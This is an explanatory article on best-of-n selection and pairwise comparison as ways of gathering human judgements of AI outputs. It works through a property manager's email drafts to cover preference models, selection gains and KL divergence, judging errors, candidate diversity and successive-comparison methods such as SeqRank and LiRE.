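# Best-of-n selection and pairwise comparison as ways of getting human judgement into AI systems

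## Two ways of asking people to judge AI outputs

Best-of-n selection and pairwise comparison are two ways to apply human judgement to an AI system's outputs. In best-of-n selection, the system generates several outputs for the same prompt, and a person or a model keeps the best one. In pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and says which is better, and a series of these comparisons can cover a larger set. Developers use both methods when no program can measure quality directly, as with the tone of a letter or the usefulness of a summary. They use the judgements to choose an output for a user and to train the system to produce better ones.

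In response to a prompt, a language model writes four drafts (A, B, C and D) of an email telling tenants that their water will be off on Thursday morning. Each draft is a candidate, meaning one output that the model generated for a given prompt and that a judge sees. The property manager reads all four and picks C. Her choice is one judgement, meaning one person's answer to one question about candidates. The letter n stands for the number of candidates in the question (here 4) and m for the number of judgements (here 1).

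She could also compare the same drafts two at a time. She prefers B to A, because A leaves out what time the water comes back. She then compares B with C and prefers C, which she also prefers to D. She has reached the same draft by answering three questions, each with n = 2. This is successive comparison, a series of pairwise comparisons in which what the judge sees next depends on earlier answers. Finding a winner among n candidates this way takes n − 1 answers. Judging every possible pair would take n(n − 1)/2, which is six for four drafts.

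The two methods give different information. Her single choice from four drafts shows that she prefers C to A, B and D, but not how she would order those three. The series of comparisons shows that she prefers B to A, C to B and C to D. We can infer that she also prefers C to A only if her preferences are consistent, and people's preferences sometimes are not. With only two drafts, the methods are the same, because picking the best of two is a pairwise comparison. Some developers instead ask for a ranking, a single judgement that puts all n candidates in order.

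### Why people compare instead of scoring

The manager could have marked each draft out of ten instead. The researcher Paul Christiano argued against this in *Optimizing with comparisons* and *Efficient feedback*, two posts on his AI control blog (a Future of Life Institute bibliography dates other posts there to between 2014 and 2016). Imagining himself as the rater, he wrote, "I often lack an absolute sense of how good an option is". His intuitive rating of an action depended on what the system was capable of and what else it might have done. Comparing two actions gives the rater one of those alternatives.

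Another problem with scores, according to Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons*, is that they must be both very sensitive and very consistent to be useful. Suppose two drafts differ by one clumsy sentence. If the manager gives both a 7, training on her scores provides no incentive to remove the sentence. If she gives one 7.1 and the other 7.0, she has to apply that fine distinction consistently across hundreds of drafts, some read weeks apart. Even a rater who was sensitive and consistent on average would add noise to each score, and a direct comparison avoids some of that noise. Christiano thought comparisons would help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad and their scores would presumably cluster at the bottom of the scale.

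Scores become harder to use as the system improves. A draft that earned 8 in the first month may be worse than anything the model writes in the sixth, so the rater must either mark more strictly, which makes the old scores misleading, or crowd the new drafts between 9 and 10. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater is still asked which draft is better, even when both are good. *Efficient feedback* makes a similar point about a model that learns to stand in for the rater. Scores would need continual adjustment, while the same model of comparisons stays usable as the outputs become more sophisticated.

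*Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* argues more generally that estimating the value of each option separately and taking the higher estimate is not always the best way to choose between two. Drafts B and C illustrate why this is plausible. If they have the same greeting and apology, the manager can ignore those parts and compare only the sentence that differs. To score either draft alone, she would have to decide what the greeting and apology are worth.

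Experience with language models has mostly supported Christiano. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) notes that people in early experiments struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. However, it reports this only in a footnote, without figures.

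*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using art. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. The experts gave about twelve times as many pairwise answers as scores (45,900 against 3,750), which by itself could have made the rankings steadier, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. The study used human paintings and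 expert judges, so the size of the gap may not carry over to emails or computer code.

The same study also found that comparisons show which of two paintings an expert prefers, but not whether either is good. Similarly, in the tenants' case, C may be the best of four drafts and still not fit to send. To tie the rankings of paintings to the 1–5 scale, Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on as fixed points. Without these fixed points, the average gap between two methods of computing scores from the same comparisons widened from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

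### From answers to hidden scores

Comparisons can still yield numbers if one assumes that each candidate has a hidden score and that judges choose the higher-scoring candidate more often, though not always. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each candidate a probability of one half; a lead of 1 gives the better candidate 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, which is the missing fixed point again, in algebraic form. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the same relation in terms of odds: the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that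 a person prefers one response to the other.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to questions with more than two candidates. For candidates with scores s₁ to sₙ,

P(candidate i is chosen) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose draft A has a score of 1 and the other three drafts each have a score of 0. Since e^0 is 1, the chance that the manager picks A is e/(e + 3), or about 0.48. Each of the others has a chance of about 0.17. The manager would therefore choose A over any one of the others 73% of the time, but would choose it from all four slightly less than half the time.

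The model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The judge picks the best of all the candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For the order A, B, C, D, it is 0.48 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.08.

Both formulas assume that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever other options are available. In the example, the odds are 2.718 to 1 whether there are two drafts or four. Real judges can violate this assumption. Suppose the manager likes a formal draft and a chatty draft equally well, so that each has an even chance. If we add a copy of the chatty draft with one comma moved, the formulas give each of the three a probability of one third, so the formal draft's chance falls from a half to a third. But a manager who is really choosing between formal and chatty would still pick the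 formal draft about half the time. The case is realistic because candidates sampled from one model are often alike, and Ziegler and colleagues observe that pairs of similar outputs played a large part in their training.

### Three things called "best-of-n"

Defining "best-of-n" requires two more terms. The policy is the model that generates the outputs, here the one that writes the emails. A reward model is a second model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Its scores replace the hidden scores in the formulas, and training adjusts the reward model until the formulas give high probability to the answers people gave.

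When the property manager picks C and sends it, she is doing best-of-n selection to get an output she can use. A company could do this without her by having its policy model write four drafts, scoring them with a reward model, and sending tenants the highest-scoring one. The reward model would still be based on human judgements, but people may have made those judgements months earlier, about other prompts.

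Developers also use the name "best-of-n" when no output is sent to a user. They generate n candidates, choose the best, and pair it with one of the others as a training example of what to prefer and what to avoid. Either a person or a reward model may choose. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar with human judges, but kept all four candidates, so each answer compared the winner with three others at once. Without further description, "best of 16" could mean that a person read all sixteen outputs or that only a reward model judged them.

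Whoever picks the winner, the choice can be used in two separate ways. Delivering the winning draft improves the response to one prompt and leaves the policy unchanged. Training on the choice changes how a model scores or writes responses to other prompts, and the winning draft itself can be discarded. One choice can be used both ways, as when the manager sends draft C and the software company stores her choice for training.

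### What each procedure costs

The work involved in collecting judgements can be measured by the answers people give, the outputs they read, the outputs the policy generates, or the minutes people spend, and these measures do not rise and fall together. Suppose the prompt is now a report that takes ten minutes to read, the candidates are four summaries that take a minute each, and judges reread both summaries at every comparison. Counting only reading time, the two methods compare as follows.

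| Procedure | Answers | Outputs read, with rereading | Outputs generated | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person picks the best of four | 1 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| One person makes three successive comparisons | 3 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Three people make one successive comparison each | 3 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| One person compares all six pairs | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| A reward model picks the best of four | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

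Picking the best of four takes a third as many answers as successive comparison. It saves very little time if one person does all the comparing, but much more if each comparison goes to someone new, who must first read the report. The zeros in the last row exclude the judgements used to train the reward model.

Published counts of human judgements use different units, often under the same name. The "5,000 comparisons" that Ziegler and colleagues collected for each of their style tasks were choices among four texts, so judges saw 20,000 outputs per task. Ouyang and colleagues instead count a ranking of K candidates as K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. A ranking of four therefore counts as 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine as 36, although the judge reads only nine outputs to produce those 36. Their reward-model training set covers about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt received one ranking, that is 33,000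 judgements, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

### From video clips to rankings

Pairwise comparison is much older than AI. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a mathematical treatment in 1927. In its recent history in machine learning, developers have largely varied n, the number of outputs a person compares at once. In 2017 researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and taught some new behaviours with about an hour of human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text in 2019 and raised n to four, reasoning that a judge who has already read and understood the prompt may as well consider more than two responses to it. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs for their work on summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine responses at a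 time to collect comparisons faster.

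## Choosing the best of n outputs

In standard best-of-n selection, the policy writes n outputs from the same prompt, each independently of the others. The judge then reads all n and keeps the best. In this section, n is the number of outputs the judge reads, which equals the number generated unless stated otherwise.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole procedure as a new policy. At n = 1, it is the same as the model's original policy. As n grows, its outputs become better by the judge's standard and less typical of what the model writes unaided. The mathematics of both changes is simplest when the judge never makes mistakes.

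### How often the winner beats a single draft

Suppose the manager of a second building uses the same policy but sends the first draft the policy writes. How often does the first manager, who picks the best of n drafts, send the better notice?

The first manager has n drafts and the second has one, all from the same source. Each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the first manager has the best one is n/(n + 1). If she always picks the best of her drafts, this is also her win rate, which is 67% with two drafts, 80% with four and 94% with sixteen.

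The argument assumes only that no two drafts are equally good. If ties are possible and count as half a win, Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. In their extreme case, a policy has only two possible outputs, one better than the other, each with a probability of one half. With a large n the judge nearly always gets the better output, but a single draw also gets it half the time, so the win rate never rises above 75%. For longer texts the shortfall is tiny, because it is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability of the policy's most likely output.

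### How much better the winner is

The size of the improvement depends on how much the drafts vary, so a win rate alone does not show it. Researchers usually assume that quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and measure the gain in standard deviations of quality among drafts for the same prompt. If the manager's drafts average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 1.03 standard deviations means her chosen draft averages 7.03.

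| n | Win rate against one draft | Expected gain (standard deviations) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 98% | 2.34 | 2.88 |

The gains come from an integral that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out:

expected gain = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of drafts at quality x, and Φ(x) is the share of drafts below x. For the winner to have quality x, one draft must have that quality and the other n − 1 must fall below it, and any of the n drafts could be the winner. The integral has no simple general solution, so *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a table of numerical values.

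The returns diminish quickly. Going from one draft to two gains 0.56. Going from 16 to 64 gains about the same, 0.58, but the judge has to read 48 more drafts.

This follows from the shape of the bell curve, where the share of drafts more than t standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of n drafts should score near the level that about one draft in n exceeds, and setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). This is an upper bound, and a loose one when n is small, as the last column of the table shows. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected maximum never exceeds it, even if the draws are not independent. For independent draws, it also gives a lower bound of about 0.68 √(ln n), so the true gain grows at the same slow rate.

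Each further standard deviation therefore takes more drafts than the last. Gaining one takes four drafts, gaining two takes 27, and gaining three takes more than 400. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on errors in best-of-n selection, shows that for normal tails, raising the top score by one unit means multiplying n by a factor that grows exponentially with the score already reached. These figures assume that quality is normally distributed. If quality had a hard maximum, as when a translation can be no better than correct, the gain would level off sooner. If the policy occasionally wrote something brilliant, the gain would keep growing for longer.

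### How far selection moves the policy

Developers want to know how far selection takes the outputs from the original policy as well as how much it improves them. A small distance suggests that the system keeps most of its other abilities. The standard measure is KL divergence, and the standard formula for best-of-n selection, using natural logarithms, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64.

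The formula follows from the same reasoning as the integral. Let u be the chance that a fresh draft would be worse than a given one. Selection multiplies the given draft's likelihood by n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 drafts must all be worse. With n = 4, a draft near the very top becomes four times as likely to appear, and a draft of median quality becomes half as likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor across the winners. A divergence of 0.64 nats therefore means that a typical winner is about 1.9 times as likely under selection as under the original policy, and 1.84 nats means about six times.

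Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46 nats. It can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is the divergence of a policy that always gives the better output. The formula keeps rising with n and gives 1.84 at n = 16.

The size of the gap depends on n multiplied by the original probability of the chosen output. When this product is far below 1, the policy is unlikely to write the same thing twice, and the formula is nearly right. The gap can grow without limit when the product is far above 1. A hundred-word email has so many possible versions that each is very improbable, so the formula should be accurate for the property manager. It is a poor estimate for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found it loose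 even at n of about 20. Published charts that plot improvement against this formula therefore make best-of-n selection look less efficient than it is, especially for prompts with short, predictable answers.

### What judging errors cost

Human judges make errors. Suppose the manager perceives each draft's quality as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the errors have the same standard deviation as true quality, 1, then her impressions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The draft she likes best of four seems to her √2 × 1.03 = 1.46 above average. But only half of the variance in her impressions comes from true quality, so the expected true gain is half of that, 0.73.

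In general, if σ is the standard deviation of true quality and r is the correlation between perceived and true quality,

true gain = r × σ × (the error-free gain from the table)

If the errors are as large as the real spread, r is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Breeders have long used an equivalent rule, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected animals' advantage their offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to AI systems that keep whichever of several proposed changes scores best.

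The manager's other 0.73 is an overestimate. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives its size and connects it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overvalued the item. Both the overestimate and the real gain grow with n. The score used to choose the winner is therefore a poor guide to how good the winner is, and a fresh judgement of the winner avoids the problem.

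More drafts can make up for a judge's errors. A judge with r = 0.71 needs nine drafts to match what an error-free judge gains from four. But a judge with r = 0.25 gains only 0.44 from choosing among sixteen drafts, less than an error-free judge gains from two.

The very best draft also becomes harder to pick as n grows. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a judge with r = 0.25 picks the best of two drafts 58% of the time, but the best of sixteen 13% of the time. Over the same range, the expected gain triples from 0.14 to 0.44. The gain matters more for most purposes, since a judge who narrowly misses the best of sixteen drafts may still have chosen a very good one.

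The formula needs the correlation among candidates for the same prompt, which can be much lower than the correlation across a whole dataset. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the language model GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.47, partly because some prompts had better responses overall and GPT-5 scored those responses higher. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The formula would therefore predict 27% of the gain that perfect selection offers over a random pick, but GPT-5 achieved 21%. It used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of pairs tied and chance often decided the winner. The same arithmetic applies to human judges. Two reviewers who agree that complaints are harder to answer than enquiries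 may still be unable to pick the best answer to one complaint.

The formula also assumes that the errors are random, and Arbuzov distinguishes such errors from lasting bias. If the manager is equally harsh on every draft, her choice does not change. If she favours long drafts, however, a larger n gives her more chances to find a long one, and her notices grow longer without necessarily improving.

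### What the policy can and cannot write

Selection can only return a draft that the policy has written. If 5% of the policy's drafts for a prompt are acceptable, the chance that at least one of n drafts is acceptable is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Drafts read | Chance of at least one acceptable draft |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |

If 20% of drafts were acceptable, four drafts would give better than even odds of at least one acceptable draft, and 14 would give a 95% chance. Raising the policy's share of acceptable drafts from 5% to 20% cuts the judge's reading by about three quarters. Reading more drafts cannot help if none is ever acceptable, as when the prompt leaves out the date of the water shutdown.

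The 5% success rate has to hold for the prompt in question. A policy could average 5% across prompts by always succeeding on one prompt in twenty and always failing on the rest. For that policy, drawing 59 drafts would work no better than drawing one.

A judge who knows what counts as acceptable can read drafts one at a time and stop at the first that passes, instead of fixing n in advance. If 5% of drafts are acceptable, this takes 20 drafts on average. Beirami and colleagues call the method rewind-and-repeat. If the standard is "in the top quarter of what this policy writes", the judge reads four drafts on average and the result beats a single draw 87.5% of the time, against 80% for the best of four. The method does better because the judge can stop after an excellent first draft and never has to settle for the best of a bad set. However, it moves the outputs further from the original policy,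 with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats instead of 0.64, and Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n selection gives the better win rate for a given KL divergence. It also requires the judge to apply the same absolute standard to every draft, which comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

### Candidates that are too alike

All these gains are multiples of the spread in quality, so four nearly identical drafts are hardly worth reading. Errors make matters worse, because they do not necessarily shrink along with the differences. If the spread is halved, an error-free judge loses half the gain. The manager whose errors were as large as the original spread still has to read four drafts, but her gain from choosing the best falls by more than two thirds, from 0.73 to 0.23, because the differences are smaller and she is also worse at detecting them.

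As *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains, two independent samples can land on the same idea because neither depends on the other. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each word, makes individual outputs more varied, but they are still independent and can still repeat an idea.

Researchers disagree about how similar the outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models repeat themselves and one another even on open-ended prompts, sometimes word for word. It reported that responses to its best-known prompt, a request for a metaphor involving time, formed just two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 750 responses. They found one dominant idea and a long tail of rarer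 ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and the next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. They also pointed out that the original study had no human responses for comparison, and that people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Time produced some of the least varied responses among the twelve topics they tried.

Repetition limits a judge's choice of candidates even if people would be just as repetitive. If each response has an 80.5% chance of mentioning a river, every candidate will mention one in 42% of sets of four, and a judge who wants something else won't be able to choose it. The long tail is more encouraging because it shows that the models can produce alternatives, which developers might bring out by changing how they sample.

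A narrow set of candidates also distorts what developers learn about people's preferences. A grieving person who would have preferred a religious message cannot show it by choosing among four secular ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences among responses to everyday prompts varied far more than the responses of 21 language models did. When the researchers drew four independent responses per prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

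Asking a single model to write all four responses together, and to make them "represent diverse values", raised those shares to 60% and 53%, although the prompt did not name the values. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons, most of them in languages other than English. For each comparison, an annotator picked one of four responses, so the annotators read about four times that many responses in total.

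Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, tested two such methods more generally. The model either lists all n candidates in a single pass or writes them one after another with the earlier ones in view. Both methods produced more diverse responses than independent sampling, at comparable quality. Rewording the prompt is simpler still, but may achieve less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

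Developers can also generate many more outputs than the judge will read. The method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* generates a large pool of outputs, for example 400, and selects ten that are individually probable and differ from one another in meaning, as measured by a second model. The judge still reads only ten outputs, but the method uses more computation. Like any selection method, it cannot supply answers that are missing from the pool. In a test on ambiguous database questions, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid interpretations on average.

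Diversity can also lower quality. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that diversity is worth having only if it widens the range of valid, useful outputs. When *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* applied its method to school mathematics problems and favoured diversity as strongly as possible, the share of correct solutions fell from 68% to 50%. The chance that at least one of ten solutions was correct barely changed, from 92.5% to 91.5%. A judge would have had more wrong solutions to read and no better chance of finding a right one.

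Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on n. For an error-free judge, the expected quality of the winner is the average quality plus the spread multiplied by the gain in the first table. Suppose a more diverse method widens the spread by 0.3 standard deivations and lowers the average by the same amount. With two candidates, the wider spread adds 0.17, so the expected winner is worse. With four, it adds 0.31, and the two effects nearly cancel. With sixteen, it adds 0.53, so the expected winner is better.

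## Comparing outputs two at a time in succession

The property manager used the simplest form of successive comparison on her four drafts. She kept the winner of each comparison and set it against a new draft, the challenger. Counts in this section are of answers given unless otherwise stated.

If the policy writes each challenger independently and the manager never makes a mistake, her n − 1 pairwise comparisons select the same draft as a single best-of-n choice would.

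Mistakes make the order of the comparisons matter. Suppose a judge picks the better of any two drafts 90% of the time. If the winner of each comparison is then compared with the next draft, the best of 16 drafts is the final winner only 46% of the time, because a draft that arrives early has to win up to 15 comparisons in a row. In a knockout tournament, which also takes 15 comparisons, the best draft has to win only four and is the final winner 66% of the time.

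Successive comparison is worth the extra answers it requires only if each answer shapes the next question. An answer can change what the policy writes next, as when the challenger is a revision of the current winner. It can also change which drafts the manager compares, or make some comparisons unnecessary.

### Narrowing down one setting

The advantage is easiest to see with a single adjustable setting. Suppose the manager's software can write the notice at any length within some range, and her preferences are single-peaked, meaning that one length is ideal and notices get steadily worse as they get shorter or longer than that. She compares two notices whose lengths are just below and just above the middle of the range. Her answer shows which half contains the ideal length. She then compares two notices near the middle of that half, and so on. Ten answers narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its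 original size.

She could instead choose once among 11 evenly spaced lengths. The ideal must then lie between the winner's two neighbours, which leaves a sixth of the range.

| Method | Answers | Outputs generated | Outputs read, with rereading | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among 11 lengths | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1/6 |
| Keep the winner, with well-placed challengers | 10 | 11 | 20 | 1/123 |
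| A new pair near the midpoint each time | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1/1,024 |

The middle row shows golden-section search, a standard method for finding a peak. The first two candidates sit 38% and 62% of the way along the range. Her answer rules out the part of the range on the far side of the loser from the winner. The winner then sits 38% or 62% of the way along what remains, so the software has to write only one new notice for the next comparison. She sees as many different notices as in the single choice, but the software uses her earlier answers to place each new one where it is most useful.

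People cannot make comparisons as fine as this arithmetic requires. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, imagine a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve the range, but the owner would have no idea. Golden-section search starts with speeds further apart, but they also get close together by the end. If the owner cannot feel a difference of less than one mile per hour, her answers after three or four halvings are guesses.

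A halving search also never returns to a part of the range it has ruled out. If each of ten answers has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and a mistake on the first question rules out the half of the range that contains the ideal.

### The optometrist's algorithm

An optometrist finds the right lens by showing the patient two at a time and asking which is clearer. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, used the same idea to let 30 students and researchers tune how a robot arm handed them an object. Each participant tuned five settings, one after another: the arm's speed, the three coordinates of the place where it offered the object, and how hard the person had to pull before it let go.

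For each setting, participants first compared the lowest value with the highest, and then compared the winner with the midpoint. The program then kept the preferred handover and moved the other option one fixed step at a time, continuing in the same direction if the participant chose the new option and reversing if they kept the old one. The search ended when the two options were less than a step apart, or when the same option had won four times in a row.

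This does not halve the range, but that makes little difference when the five settings have only six to nine possible values each. Strict halving would have taken at most 17 answers, and participants gave about 19. They took 10 to 12 minutes and experienced about 40 handovers. They rated the workload as low, and 26 of the 30 agreed that they might use the method again, though two complained that it was repetitive.

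It is less clear whether the participants ended up with the handover they wanted. Gupte and colleagues asked them to pick out their own tuned handover from a pair in which the other differed by one or two steps in a single setting. Participants chose correctly 75% of the time when the speed differed, 58% when the force differed and 53% when the location differed, compared with 50% for guessing. Apparently, most people could not have perceived any finer tuning, at least for location. The tuned handovers were smoother by objective measures, with less delay between the robot's actions and the person's. However, the study compared them only with a fixed, roughly average set of values that participants had tried beforehand, so practice could explain part of the improvement. It also did not test a rival method such as sliders.

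Many participants also wanted a lighter pull than the lowest value available. As with best-of-n selection, the judge can choose only from what the system can produce.

Physicists had already used a similar algorithm on a much larger problem. In 2017 Baltz and colleagues reported that it had helped them achieve sustained net heating of the plasma in a fusion experiment. According to Gupte and colleagues, that approach can tune several thousand parameters at a time because it takes random steps and changes related settings together.

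### Searching several settings together

Tuning one setting at a time can fail when the settings interact. The manager may like short notices if they are formal and longer ones if they are chatty. Preferential Bayesian optimisation deals with this by modelling her hidden score for every combination of length and formality. The model, usually a Gaussian process, estimates the score for each combination and how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that similar combinations have similar scores, so when she prefers a short formal notice to a long chatty one, the estimates rise for all fairly short, fairly formal notices, including those she has never seen.

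The software then uses the estimates to choose the next pair. It typically pairs the best combination so far with one that might be better, either because its estimate is high or because the model is still very uncertain about it. Her answer updates the model, and the cycle repeats. Since each answer also changes the estimates for similar combinations, the search can reach a good combination without trying most of the others.

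The questions can offer more than two options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) develops ways to choose questions for Gaussian-process models of preferences, and describes how robots can learn from best-of-many choices and rankings. With four candidates, either kind of question supplies several comparisons in one answer. But the software must pick all four before it learns anything about them, whereas with three successive pairs it can adjust its choice of candidates after each of the first two answers.

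Only an experiment could show which effect is larger. Bıyık and colleagues' formulas allow any number of options per question, but all their experiments used two. Their robots also learned how much weight to give a few known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, which is a simpler problem than modelling an unknown surface.

### Comparisons that nobody made

Consistent preferences imply answers the judge never gave, such as the manager's preference for C over A. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these implied preferences to teach robots from comparisons of short clips of movement. The usual procedure shows a new pair each time, so N answers require 2N clips and give N training pairs. Their method, SeqRank, carries one clip over to the next question, so N answers require only N +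 1 clips and, with the implied preferences, give more than N training pairs.

How many more depends on which clip stays. If the judge compares each clip with the one just before it, a long series gives 1.39 training pairs per answer on average. If she keeps the winner, it gives almost 2. To see why, consider the kth clip in a random order. It is the best so far with probability 1/k, and in that case it beats all k − 1 earlier clips by implication, which adds k − 1 pairs. Otherwise it loses to the current winner and adds just one pair, because nobody knows how it compares with the rest. The average number of pairs from this answer is

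(1/k) × (k − 1) + ((k − 1)/k) × 1 = 2 − 2/k

The bonus builds up slowly. Four drafts give 1.28 pairs per answer on average, and it takes 100 drafts to reach 1.92.

In simulations where each method got the same number of answers, keeping the winner raised the robots' final reward by 29% over fresh pairs in five movement tasks. In six object-handling tasks, it raised the success rate by 25%, from about 66% to 82%. Comparing each clip with the previous one gained only 10.3% in the movement tasks and 1.2% in the object-handling tasks. Nearly two thirds of the 29% came from one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, where results varied widely between runs. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers and never made a mistake.

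Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and keeping the winner beat fresh pairs by 47.7%. Five people are too few to show how large the advantage is. The participants' opinions may be more informative. Their average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5 when they kept the winner and 2.20 with fresh pairs, and they said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite.

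*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea with LiRE, a method that builds a complete ranking by binary insertion. The judge compares a new clip with one in the middle of the ranked list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the answer, and so on until the new clip has a place. If the judge calls two clips equal, they share a place.

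With 100 answers, LiRE typically built a list of about 47 clips in about nine groups. Every pair in the list became a training pair, which gave more than 11 pairs per answer, compared with about 2.2 for SeqRank in the same tests. In eight object-handling tasks with 500 simulated answers, robots trained with LiRE succeeded 75% of the time and those trained with SeqRank 62%. With 1,000 answers, the rates were 83% and 67%. LiRE's clips were less varied, because it used only about one new clip for every two answers, while SeqRank used one per answer and fresh pairs use two.

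Eleven training pairs are less informative than eleven separate answers because they follow logically from what the judge has already said, but they put that information in a form that helps training. A ranked list shows that the top clip beats the bottom one by more than it beats the runner-up. Choi and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn this from fresh pairs, where each clip is compared with only one other.

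### How one wrong answer spreads

SeqRank and LiRE assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. One mistaken answer can therefore produce many mistaken training pairs. Suppose the manager has kept the best of 50 drafts and carelessly prefers an average 51st. The new draft is then taken to beat all 50, and about 25 of those pairs are false. Some of the same errors will carry over to the next good draft that replaces it.

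A ranked list has a similar weakness. If a new draft is better than all 100 in the list, but the manager wrongly places it below the middle one in her first comparison, it will win every later comparison and end up just under the middle, with 50 worse drafts ranked above it.

Most errors should do less harm than this, because people usually make them when two drafts are close in quality. If the new draft belongs one place above the middle, the same wrong answer puts it one place below, and only one pair is in the wrong order. The more harmful mistakes come from inattention or clicking the wrong button.

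Choi and colleagues tested the dangerous kind of error by reversing up to 30% of the simulated answers at random. LiRE's success rate fell less steeply than that of a similar method trained on fresh pairs. In one task, pulling a lever, LiRE with 30% of the answers reversed still did better than the other method with none reversed. This is probably because each clip appears in many pairs, so correctly ordered pairs can outweigh wrongly ordered ones. Choi and colleagues also report that LiRE remained effective with human judges, whose preferences may not have been transitive.

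### Choosing which pair to show

If the manager is almost certain to prefer B to A, the system will learn very little from her answer. A simple rule is to estimate the probability p that one candidate beats the other, and show the pair for which p(1 − p) is largest. The product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The rule gives a pair of identical candidates the highest possible score, because their p is exactly 0.5, although the judge's answer reveals nothing. Very similar pairs score almost as well, and the judge finds them hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical pairs also get the highest score under a closely related method that was then the state of the art.

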